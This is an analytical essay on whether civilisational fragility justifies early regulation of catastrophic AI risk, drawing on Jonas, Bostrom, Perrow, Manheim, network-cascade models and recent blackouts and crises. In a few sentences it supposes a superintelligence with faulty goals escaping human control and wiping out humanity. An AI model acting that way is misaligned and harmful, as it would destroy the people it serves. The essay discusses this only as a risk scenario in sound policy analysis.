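# The fragility of civilisation as an argument for acting early on catastrophic AI risk

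## The argument and its premises

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence, through misuse, accident or loss of human control, causes harm on the scale of a worldwide disaster. Governments can regulate against such harm before anyone has suffered it, or wait until an accident shows them what to regulate. Some advocates of early regulation argue that modern civilisation is fragile, that a big enough shock could do irreparable damage, and that a law passed afterwards would protect very little. This argument appears in newspapers, usually in a few sentences, but it has a longer history in philosophy, where its separate steps are easier to see.

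In April 2026 The Progressive, an American political magazine, published an op-ed by a university student who had interviewed AI safety researchers. The student rejected a "reactive model of governance" because an AI catastrophe, unlike an oil spill or a building collapse, might not become apparent until it was too late. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act provide for safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and penalties. The student calls them proposed bills, but both had already become law. The student argues that they cover ongoing oversight but not the crisis itself, because companies in California have fifteen days to report a catastrophe and no public body then has the power to respond. The student wants emergency legislation ready in advance and legal authority to shut down a dangerous system the moment a crisis begins.

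Two months later The Irish Times carried a Financial Times column that reached a similar conclusion, though its writer was more sceptical at the outset. The columnist grants that nobody knows how fast or how far AI will change the economy, and cites an International Labour Organisation estimate that only 3.3 per cent of world employment falls into the most exposed category. The columnist still warns that civilisation "might not survive" the shocks and argues that "uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency". For the columnist, readiness includes testing AI software before release, as drug companies must test medicines, along with criminal and civil liability for owners and managers and a global agreement on testing and liability.

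Both writers want proactive policy, which is made before the harm and based on foresight. Reactive policy is made after the harm and uses the lessons learned from it. Proactive policy can be either precaution or preparation. Testing before release is precaution, because it restricts an activity over a serious possible harm that nobody has yet demonstrated. Emergency law written in advance is preparation, because it readies society for when the activity goes wrong without restricting it.

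The choice affects how much an advocate has to prove. A shutdown power is useful only if officials can recognise the crisis and still have time to act. So the student can argue that a response beginning with weeks of congressional debate would come too late, but not that every response after the onset would. Relying on officials to recognise the crisis is also in tension with the worry that the catastrophe might begin without clear warning. If that worry is sound, it is a better reason for testing than for a shutdown power.

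### Five premises and a conclusion

Neither writer sets out the steps. Spelled out, they are these:

1. Civilisation is fragile: a large shock would do it harm out of proportion to the size of the shock.
2. AI could deliver a shock large enough to cause such harm.
3. The damage might be irreversible.
4. A response after the fact would come too late.
5. Early measures exist at an acceptable cost.

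Therefore, governments should act before the harm.

The more fragile civilisation is, the smaller the shock needed to make it collapse. Let *s\** be the smallest shock that would bring about collapse, meaning a large and lasting loss of population, institutions and productive capacity. To call civilisation fragile is to say that *s\** is low. Premise 2 is that there is some real probability of AI causing a shock at least that large. If civilisation is not fragile, *s\** is higher, and the advocate has to assume a far more powerful AI, perhaps one able to kill or subjugate people however sturdy their institutions are. The argument can still work, but the advocate then has to defend claims about superintelligence instead of relying on the weakness of power grids and supply chains.

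Without premise 2, there is no case for regulating AI in particular. Pandemics and nuclear war also threaten a fragile civilisation. A government that doubted AI could do comparable damage would spend its money on food reserves and hospitals, which help in a disaster whatever its cause.

Without premise 3, the damage is reversible, so the argument no longer concerns an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The disaster could still be a global catastrophe, a vast worldwide disaster that might kill hundreds of millions of people but from which humanity could recover. There would no longer be a special reason for refusing to wait, and survivors who recovered could also learn from what happened. The case for early regulation would then depend on how its costs and benefits compare with those of other ways of saving lives, and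 it may well be the better option.

Whether a loss would be permanent is a separate question from whether a response would come too late, though the two are easily confused. A slow process might end in permanent loss but give governments decades of warning in which to prevent the worst. A disaster might also happen too fast for any response, yet the survivors might rebuild within a generation. Showing that the final damage would be permanent therefore does not establish that waiting is a mistake. An advocate must also show that there would be no usable warning event, meaning a limited harm or near miss that reveals the larger danger while there is still time to act.

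Premise 5 gets the least attention in the newspapers. Without it, the argument identifies a risk but gives no reason to act, because either no known measure works or the drawbacks of those that do, whether expense, lost liberty or new dangers, outweigh the benefit of reducing the risk. The Irish Times columnist recognises part of this problem: Anthropic may want to slow down, but it cannot control its competitors, so a testing regime would have to apply globally. That makes it doubtful whether a workable measure exists, as well as whether its drawbacks would be acceptable.

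Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. Premises 2 and 3 concern what could or might happen, which may be very unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a one in ten chance of causing a very large shock, and that there are then even chances at each step that society fails to absorb it, that no response arrives in time and that recovery never comes. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25 per cent. Whether a government should act on a probability like that depends on some rule for weighing unlikely disasters, so the argument needs such a rule as well as its premises. Hans Jonas and Nick Bostrom, the two philosophers who did most to shape the argument, each supplied one.

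### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He argued that modern technology has effects that reach further than anyone can foresee, and that the stakes have grown faster than our ability to predict. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes his practical rule to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". In practice, this means that when forecasts conflict and one of them ends in ruin, policymakers should act on that one. Jonas based the rule on what he called an ethical axiom, that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole.

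Jonas called the method a "heuristics of fear". He thought people find out what they value by imagining its loss, because "we know much sooner what we do not want than what we want". Nuclear war readily frightens people, but the fate of descendants they will never meet does not, so Jonas made it a duty to imagine the distant harm and to let oneself be moved by it. The imagined harm illustrates what is at stake and need not be an accurate forecast, and on his account the moral principle can be certain even if the science is not.

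His own examples were mostly gradual. Production, consumption and population rise until they pass some ecological threshold, after which the process sustains itself. This gives premise 4 a different basis from the op-ed's. Even without a sudden blow, the response comes too late because people cross the threshold before they feel the harm.

Jonas's rule applies whenever ruin is possible, which makes it very strong, perhaps too strong. Prevention could also end in ruin, for example if a ban on some technology left humanity without a defence it later needed, and the rule gives no way to choose between two predictions of ruin. It is also stricter than the precautionary principle, a legal doctrine that comes in several versions and that commentators often trace to Jonas. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, argues that the two differ in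 how they treat uncertainty. Regulators who apply the precautionary principle take provisional measures and adjust them as the science improves, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never lift and made the duty absolute. Guillaume finds the legal principle too weak for the stakes, though he concedes that Jonas left open how a democracy could put his ethics into practice.

The historian Richard Wolin pressed that last point harder, pointing to passages in which Jonas contemplates a benign tyranny to halt ecological ruin. Dinneen replies that these passages are themselves prophecies of doom, meant to provoke voluntary change before forced change becomes the only option. That may well be what Jonas intended, but a rule that forbids any gamble with survival still gives little reason to reject coercion once persuasion has failed.

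*Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas's answer to people who mock failed predictions. The prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", he wrote, and it would be unjust to deride the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. He is right that a successful warning prevents the disaster that would have vindicated it. But no disaster follows a false alarm either, so an advocate of early action cannot cite a quiet decade as proof that the precautions worked.

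### Bostrom and the end of trial and error

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect, how badly, and with what probability. He called a global risk "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover from it, a category that included even a conventional world war and a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade. An existential risk is one where the bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

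The distinction matters because people have learned to manage danger through experience. Disasters like Chernobyl, Bhopal and the influenza epidemics are of kinds that recur, and each left survivors who could do better the next time, but an existential catastrophe would leave no such opportunity. Bostrom concluded that the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience is "unworkable" for such risks. He wrote that the proactive alternative requires foresight and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and bear its costs, both moral and economic.

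Bostrom had large sacrifices in mind. In his example, a laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost any structure atom by atom. Self-replicating devices that could destroy the biosphere will soon be easy to make, and a defence against them will take much longer to develop. Bostrom would have states agree to restrict and monitor the technology, put pressure on any country that refuses, and as a last resort use force against that country, even if it has attacked nobody. He wrote that states cannot wait for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration might itself end humanity.

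Bostrom's advice on AI was quite different. He listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could die out, but he also argued for getting superintelligence early, since it could advise on policy and speed up defences against nanotechnology. He doubted that any ban could hold back a technology with large commercial potential, and preferred to influence which technologies arrive first, so that protective ones precede dangerous ones, an approach he called differential technological development. Refusing to wait for disaster leads the student in The Progressive to ask for shutdown powers, but in 2002 it led Bostrom to favour reaching superintelligence sooner. Premises 2 to 4 therefore don't determine the direction of policy, which depends on which early measures would reduce the risk.

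Bostrom returned to the subject in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he argued that permanent loss deserves its own category. He used the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the larger gap between peace and the 99 per cent war, but Parfit placed it between the two wars, because extinction also prevents all the generations that would have followed. Bostrom calculated that a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years would add up to 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation.

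At that exchange rate, nearly any preventive measure is worth taking. The rate depends on what Bostrom himself presents as simplifying assumptions: that the value of lives can be added together, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person would otherwise have existed. A reader who gives no weight to people who may never be born can still think extinction is the worst disaster, but has to weigh preventive measures against their drawbacks in a more ordinary way.

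The 2013 paper is also more wary of proactive government than one would expect from the arithmetic. Precautions have to be sufficiently right the first time because there is no chance to learn from failure, and Bostrom called this "a tall order" that few institutions can meet. Imperfect attempts can backfire, since leaders might use speculative dangers to excuse aggression, build oppressive security bureaucracies or restrict the liberties that keep a society sane. He thought the result could easily be a net increase in existential risk. This objection bears on premise 5, and it is harder to dismiss because Bostrom accepts the rest of the argument.

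He also conceded that a major disaster short of an existential one might one day jolt governments into action. He thought this would be the worst possible way to concentrate minds, but that its probability over several decades was not negligible. The concession bears on premise 4 and narrows the 2002 verdict, because although nobody learns from an extinction, people could learn from a smaller accident with the same causes if it came first and left them time.

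Bostrom's argument rests on irreversibility and does not require civilisation to be fragile. In his scenario, a superintelligence with faulty goals wipes out humanity through its enormous intellectual advantage, and deeper food stocks would make no difference. Fragility matters only for what he called "crunches", in which people survive but never regain or surpass present technology. In 2002 he thought a collapsed civilisation might fail to recover if its predecessors had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals, though surviving knowledge would help. He judged a crunch much less likely than sudden extinction. The later paper adds that recovery might also be blocked by the degeneration of the human gene pool, or by an ineradicable discovery that lets tiny groups bring civilisation down, an idea he afterwards developed into the vulnerable world hypothesis.

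An advocate who starts from fragile supply chains therefore cannot simply borrow Bostrom's conclusion. They have to show that a shock could cause collapse and that the survivors might never recover. The second claim needs its own argument, because people may still know how to rebuild a society that breaks easily.

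## Say which kind of fragility is meant

People who call civilisation fragile may mean any of three things. The first is that failures cascade from one system to those that depend on it, as when a power fault stops the water pumps and then closes the hospitals. The second is that a single invention would devastate the world once enough people could use it, even if power and water were working. The third is that a society that had collapsed could never rebuild. Each claim can be true while the others are false. For example, a cascade would do little harm to a country of self-sufficient villages, but a homemade plague could still kill most of its people.

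Arguments from fragility often give evidence for one kind of fragility and draw conclusions about another. Sargentis (2025), in *Fragility in human progress*, warns that a failure in any major infrastructure "could immediately trigger an existential crisis", and cites the fires at Heathrow Airport in March 2025 and the blackout in Spain and Portugal a month later. Both are reasonable evidence that failures spread, but flights resumed and power returned, so neither suggests that a society would fail to recover, let alone that humanity was in danger.

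### One invention in many hands

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) takes up the claim that a single invention could destroy civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a technology cannot be un-invented once it is drawn.

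Bostrom's main example is a change to the history of physics. In 1933 Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and others would have discovered the method anyway. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

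The hypothesis, which generalises from the example, is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom proposes much stronger policing and global governance to address the first two features.

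Bostrom also defines "devastation" as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, or anything at least as bad. Today 15 per cent would be more than 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is over twice the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression fell far short of the economic threshold. Bostrom cites estimates that it reduced world output by no more than 15 per cent, and most of the loss was soon recovered.

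Bostrom put the bar there because he wanted to know what harm would justify drastic measures, and people who dislike surveillance might still accept it to prevent a disaster well short of extinction. A disaster could meet this bar and still be only a global catastrophe, from which the survivors recover, so the standard version doesn't support premise 3. Bostrom mentions another version that sets the bar at existential catastrophe, and an advocate whose argument needs the damage to be permanent has to defend that version.

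Only one of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability, Type 1 or "easy nukes", involves weapons that many people could use. In this case, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors have the technology and an incentive to use it. Missile submarines steadied the Cold War because neither side could expect to destroy them in a first strike. If they had been easy to track, each side would have had a reason to strike first. In Type 2b, many actors each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and the combined damage is ruinous. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, which would warm by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three.

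Type 0 is a miscalculation in which even well-coordinated actors go ahead because they wrongly think the benefits outweigh the costs. Bostrom illustrates such mistakes with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Physicists had predicted a yield of six megatons but got fifteen, because they mistakenly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Nine years earlier, other physicists had calculated that the first atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

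The type of fragility affects what an advocate can ask for. Someone who fears that AI will help terrorists make a pathogen is describing Type 1, and an obvious response is nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability. Someone who fears a reckless race between two governments is describing Type 2a, and that danger would remain even if nobody else had the technology.

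For Type 1, the risk depends on how many people can use the technology and how many of them would. Suppose a million people could each carry out an attack and one in a million of them would do so. The chance of at least one attack is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63 per cent. One attack is enough for devastation if it can start a pandemic that kills billions. If each attack destroys one city, devastation takes hundreds of attacks, which requires many more people able to carry them out. Bostrom likewise counts a technology as a Type 1 vulnerability if it makes extreme harm moderately easy to cause, or moderate harm extremely easy. Nobody knows the real share of willing attackers, though Bostrom notes that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons.

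This calculation does not include power grids or food reserves. The smallest shock that would cause collapse, *s\**, could be very large and the world would still be vulnerable, because the technology delivers shocks above it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is thus mainly a claim about how easily someone could cause an enormous shock, which is the subject of premise 2. An advocate who cites Bostrom to show that civilisation is fragile, and then cites AI-designed pathogens to show that AI could deliver the shock, is counting the same claim twice.

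Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It does not imply doom, since civilisation might leave the default condition in time. It also does not imply a date, and the urn may well contain a black ball that nobody will draw for three centuries. The hypothesis alone is therefore not enough to show that AI is the black ball or that the matter is urgent.

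### Failures that spread

The claim that failures spread has a longer record of research behind it. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, describes two properties that together let small faults grow into large accidents. A system is complex, in his sense, when its parts can interact in ways that nobody designed or foresaw. It is tightly coupled when operators cannot delay a step, change the order or find a substitute unless the designers provided for it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails everyone can see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over from an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators could have handled any of four failures separately, but the four interacted and over half of the reactor core melted.

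Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are a rare but inescapable result of how the system works. More safeguards may not help. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* argues that precautions add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. A test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

Perrow's evidence concerns single plants and organisations, though, and some of it weighs against extending his theory to civilisation. The gas leak at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, and Perrow attributed it, like Chernobyl, to large, avoidable mistakes. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal, but none met the other conditions for a disaster on that scale. Perrow concluded that catastrophes are very hard to have, because they need a lot of toxic material, the right wind, people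 nearby and no warning, all at once.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, gave the coupling of whole systems a mathematical form. Their illustration is the Italian blackout of September 2003, in which power stations and the communications network that controlled them brought each other down. The model has two networks, and each node in one depends on exactly one node in the other. It works like this:

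1. Remove a random share of the power stations. The communications nodes that depend on them fail too.
2. Some surviving stations now have no path to the main body of the power network. The model counts them as failed, along with their partners.
3. The loss of those partners cuts off more communications nodes, whose own partners fail in turn.
4. Repeat until nothing more breaks off.

Let *k* be the average number of links per node and *p* the share of nodes that survive the initial failure. In a single network with random links, a large connected core survives as long as *p* is above 1/*k*, a standard result that Buldyrev and colleagues' 2009 preprint uses for comparison. In the coupled pair, *p* must stay above about 2.455/*k*. With four links per node, a single network keeps its core until an initial failure removes 75 per cent of its nodes, while the pair loses its core at 39 per cent.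 With 2.5 links per node, the figures are 60 per cent and less than 2 per cent.

The pair also fails without much warning. With four links per node, about 31 per cent of the nodes are still working together just above the threshold, and practically none just below it. A single network shrinks gradually instead. Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, usually protect a network against random failures, but in the coupled model a hub can depend on a poorly connected partner and fail when that partner fails.

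*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) gives good reason not to apply these results directly to real infrastructure. Korkali and colleagues took a model of the Polish power grid, attached a communications network to it and knocked out 5 per cent of the nodes at random. Under the rules of Buldyrev and colleagues, each additional connection between the two networks made the outcome worse. When Korkali and colleagues modelled how electricity actually flows, more connections made the grid safer, because the control centre could see overloaded lines and cut supply or demand before the lines failed. This held even when communications nodes could lose power along with the grid around them. More connections did harm only when the loss of a communications node immediately shut down the generators and customers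 at the same point, which engineers take care to avoid.

A rough check supports this. The Polish model has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, so each node has about 2.42 links on average. With that value for *k*, the threshold of 2.455/*k* is above 1, which means a randomly wired pair of such networks would be fragmented before anything failed. Real grids are not wired at random, and the formula cannot be a guide to this one. Simple models can also understate vulnerability. Without any control network, the Polish grid was much more vulnerable than a simple contagion model implied, because power that reroutes around a fault can overload a line hundreds of miles away.

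Interdependence by itself is poor evidence of fragility. An advocate has to show that a failure in one system would disable another, and that the connection between them does not help people contain failures more than it spreads them.

### Manheim's fragile world

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, systemic fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He adds this to Bostrom's four types of vulnerability as a fifth, in which civilisation is brought down by an accumulation of technologies that are each beneficial, mixed or only moderately harmful. Neither Perrow nor Buldyrev and colleagues claim that civilisation must become ever more fragile.

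Over an indefinite period, even a small constant risk makes disaster almost certain. A disaster with a one in a thousand chance each year is more than 99 per cent likely to happen within five thousand years, even if fragility never increases. For a decision about AI law, the important question is whether fragility is growing, and how fast.

Manheim's example is farming. A family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. Losing any of them would eventually stop the farm, but neighbours were unlikely to suffer the same loss and could often lend a replacement. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialised chips and software on remote servers. If the servers go down, a maize farmer might be unable to irrigate, and a dairy farmer might not know what feed is left. Manheim thinks that the danger is probably not yet critical, but that dependence is growing and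 the old fallbacks are disappearing.

Manheim's hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and he says the failure of any one would refute it. The first is that new technology will keep favouring efficiency over robustness in at least one critical system, such as food, transport or communications. The trend would reverse if inventions began to favour robustness in all of them, and Manheim concedes that fault-tolerant computing arguably improves both efficiency and robustness. The second is that economic growth will not make society so rich that it can easily afford robustness, though fierce competition could use up even a large surplus. The third, which he considers the most critical, is that fragility will stay hard to find. If engineers could predict most failures, they could protect against each one specifically and would have less need for expensive general reserves.

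Manheim argues that the internet, an apparent counterexample, keeps working despite constant computer failures because engineers designed it to survive the faults they expected. He says such a design offers little protection against faults they did not expect. He contrasts engineered systems with ecosystems, where several different species can do the same job. An engineered backup is usually a copy of the original, with the same weaknesses.

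Fragile systems lead to collapse only if three further conditions hold. One is that society has no simpler system to fall back on, because firms have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who knew how to use it have retired. Manheim's earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), describes two hypothetical network protocols that each need the other to start. They work for years, but after a complete shutdown nobody can restart them without sending out older software by post, and the post may depend on the network.

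Another condition is that failures are rare. Engineers learn from small failures where the weaknesses are, and managers become more willing to pay for repairs. Without small failures, a society can go on building for decades past the point where it was safe, and discover the problem when there are four or five layers of technology to undo. Manheim's draft calls this a "complexity overhang". A moderate investment in reliability might therefore make things worse, by preventing the small failures but not the large one. That seems too pessimistic where engineers can also learn from drills and deliberate tests, but it does explain why a long period without failures is ambiguous evidence of safety.

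The last condition is that failures either spread from one system to another or hit many systems at once. Manheim accepts that without this condition, several large failures would be vanishingly unlikely to coincide.

He expects firms to spend too little on preventing any of this because they would bear only part of the losses. Suppose a firm worth £100 million has a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would destroy it and cost everyone else £900 million. Removing the risk is worth £1 million to the firm and £10 million to society. If the fix costs £5 million, the firm will reasonably decline to buy it. Resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock, keep essential functions going and recover, is in this respect a public good, like clean air. The argument is sound and gives governments a reason to intervene, but it does not show that underinvestment gets worse over time, which the hypothesis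 also depends on.

Perrow and Manheim partly disagree about the direction of the trend. Perrow reports that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become simpler or more loosely coupled. The jet engine is less complex than the piston engine, and air traffic control gained slack from separation rules and narrow routes. But he thinks the number and size of risky systems have increased, so individual systems may be getting safer while society depends on more of them. Neither writer measures fragility across a whole economy, and "approaches certainty" is a conjecture that rests on plausible incentives.

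Policing the apocalyptic residual, one of Bostrom's remedies, would achieve nothing against the danger Manheim describes, because that danger doesn't require anyone to want destruction. But Manheim thinks global governance and restrictions on technological development could plausibly reduce the risk a great deal.

### A hundred essential components

Manheim offers a simple model of why dependence is risky. Suppose a system needs all of its components, and component *i* has probability *F*ᵢ of failing over some period, independently of the rest. The chance that it survives is 1 − *F*ᵢ, and the chance that all of them survive is the product of those terms. The system therefore fails with probability

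1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ).

If a system needs all of its hundred components, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the probability that all hundred survive is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The system therefore has a 63 per cent chance of failing.

If each component has one equally reliable and completely independent backup, a function is lost only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The chance of losing at least one of a hundred functions is then 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent without backups.

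That result depends heavily on failures being independent. Suppose 10 per cent of them are common-cause failures, which also disable the backup because the two systems share a weakness or a supplier. They might run the same software, for example. The probability of losing each function is then 0.1 × 0.01 from a shared cause plus 0.009 × 0.009 from two separate failures, or about 0.00108. Over a hundred functions, the risk of losing at least one is back up to about 10 per cent. A second backup with the same weakness would only reduce it to about 9.5 per cent.

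With independent backups, doubling the number of components to two hundred raises the risk from 1 per cent to 2, and it would take more than a thousand components to raise it to 10 per cent. In this example, letting one failure in ten disable the backup raises the risk about as much as making the system ten times more complex.

Correlation matters even more for collapse, which takes many failures at once. If a hundred independent components have no backups and each has a 1% chance of failing, at least one will probably fail, but the chance that ten or more fail together is below one in ten million. If all hundred share a flaw that has a one in a thousand chance of making them fail together, that outcome is more than ten thousand times as likely. An advocate who wants to show that AI could bring civilisation down should therefore look for weaknesses that many systems share before counting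 components.

Manheim gives several examples of such weaknesses. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut. A study he cites found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same supplier further up the chain. Components can also share a weakness without sharing a supplier. The Spectre vulnerability affected processors of different makes because their designers had all used the same general technique for speeding up calculations.

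The formula still exaggerates the risk in some respects, because it treats every component as indispensable, every failure as total and every loss as final. People can often find substitutes. A carmaker without metallic pigment can sell cars in plain colours, and a hospital without mains power can run a generator. People also make repairs, and a two-day failure may do little harm if they have a week's stocks. If stocks outlast 99 in every 100 failures, the chance of a harmful failure drops from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent per component, and the system's risk falls to about 1 per cent, as if each component had an independent backup. Most failures are also partial. A grid that has lost some lines can usually cut off certain districts and keep supplying others.

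In other respects the formula understates fragility. It assumes that one failure never makes another more likely, so it leaves out cascades. It also takes the probabilities as given, though nobody may have found the worst weaknesses. And it gives only the chance that a system stops, which is very different from the chance that a society collapses. Anyone who quotes the 63 per cent figure should be able to say which function stops and for how long.

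### Collapse without recovery

Nothing so far shows that a collapsed society would stay collapsed. Manheim's point about missing fallbacks comes closest, but it concerns how quickly a working society could return to older methods. If the return takes ten years and the food lasts for one, the result is a catastrophe. The survivors might still rebuild over the following century, since slow progress would not be the same obstacle for them.

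In a 2018 draft, Manheim acknowledged that even if food supplies collapsed almost completely, at least one self-sufficient group would probably survive with enough genetic diversity to continue. His case for extinction relied on a separate argument that shortages would probably develop slowly enough for desperate people to find the surviving groups and fight them for supplies. The interdependence of networks does not establish this claim about how people behave in a famine.

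Some people therefore worry about recovery without thinking that collapse is inevitable. *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes a weaker version of the hypothesis on which collapse might matter as much as extinction. On this view, restarting technological society even once would be very difficult at best, each further collapse might make the next recovery harder, and a rebuilt society might have much worse values than the present one, which would be a permanent loss even if its technology fully recovered.

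Bostrom's "easy nukes" story shows how one kind of fragility could produce another. The wars end when nobody can make a bomb any more, but people remember how it was done. Once their descendants relearn how to make glass and generate electricity, they can build the weapon again and risk another collapse. Stored grain and preserved knowledge would not remove this danger, because it comes from rebuilding itself. The same stores could, however, keep ordinary supply-chain failures from turning a bad decade into the loss of civilisation, and historical evidence can partly answer whether survivors of such failures could rebuild.

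## Weigh the evidence on shocks, collapse and recovery

Premise 1 implies that shocks do harm out of proportion to their size, and recent disasters are a fair test of that. None of them was large enough to threaten collapse, so they are a poor test of premise 3, that the harm might be permanent. Evidence on premise 3 has to come from older societies and from arguments about unprecedented disasters.

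### Four recent shocks

In April 2025 the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal, one of the events that Sargentis cites as a warning. The problem was excess voltage. Voltage tends to rise when power lines carry little load, and grids hold it down with generators and special equipment that absorb what engineers call reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts in Granada dropped out. Voltage rose, and nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed a second after that by 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada loss, the peninsula had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco.

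The automatic defences in Spain and Portugal were designed for supply shortfalls rather than high voltage. They cut off customers so that demand falls to match supply, which does not lower voltage and may raise it by reducing the load on the lines. Spain also had shunt reactors, which lower voltage. About 58 per cent of their capacity was already in use at 12:32, but staff had to switch on the rest by hand and ran out of time. Spain's voltage limit for its main lines was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and left little margin below the level at which generators disconnect. The panel found no single cause and judged that the remedies were already technically feasible.

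The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that recovery began at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, when power from France reached a substation at Hernani. Every substation on the Spanish transmission grid had power by four the next morning, and 99.95 per cent of demand was restored by seven, eighteen and a half hours after the failure. Eight people may have died as a result, from causes such as candle fires and generator fumes.

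The blackout showed fragility in the sense of harm out of proportion to the shock, since the loss of about 2,000 megawatts of generation left two countries without electricity. Power also returned quickly, and the connection to France helped, much as the model of Korkali and colleagues would suggest. However, a one-day outage is weak evidence about the effects of a month-long one. Hospitals keep some generator fuel and households keep some food, and an outage that outlasted those stocks would do harm that a one-day outage does not.

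The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was a common-cause failure. The security company sent a faulty update to customers running Windows, and their computers crashed and kept crashing when they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. But large organisations tend to buy the same protection, so airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which prevented new crashes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Six days after the outage, the company reported that about 97 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online.

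The CrowdStrike outage shows how widely one supplier's mistake can spread. It gives little idea of how severe the damage could be, because the fault destroyed no data and the company told everyone how to fix it. Repairs would have taken much longer if an attacker had used the same route to wipe the disks.

The financial crisis of 2008 did more lasting harm. Losses on American mortgages had weakened banks for over a year before Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September. Banks then stopped lending to one another because none could tell which others were about to fail. World trade fell by more than a tenth in 2009 and world output by about 1 per cent. Governments halted the panic by guaranteeing deposits and putting public money into banks, while the US Federal Reserve lent dollars to other central banks. American output regained its earlier peak in about three years,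 but unemployment took nearly eight to return to its old level, and Greek output was still well below its 2007 level fifteen years later. But Greece's institutions and most of its productive capacity survived, so this was not a collapse.

COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and passed its previous level the following year. Lockdowns slowed the virus but did not stop it, and more people died where governments hesitated. Vaccines, available within a year, and immunity from infection then made it much less deadly, and the WHO ended the global emergency in May 2023. Supplies of food, water and power continued throughout. This is evidence of resilience to a disease that killed only a small share of working-age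 people. If one in five infected lorry drivers and power engineers had died, many of the others might have stayed at home.

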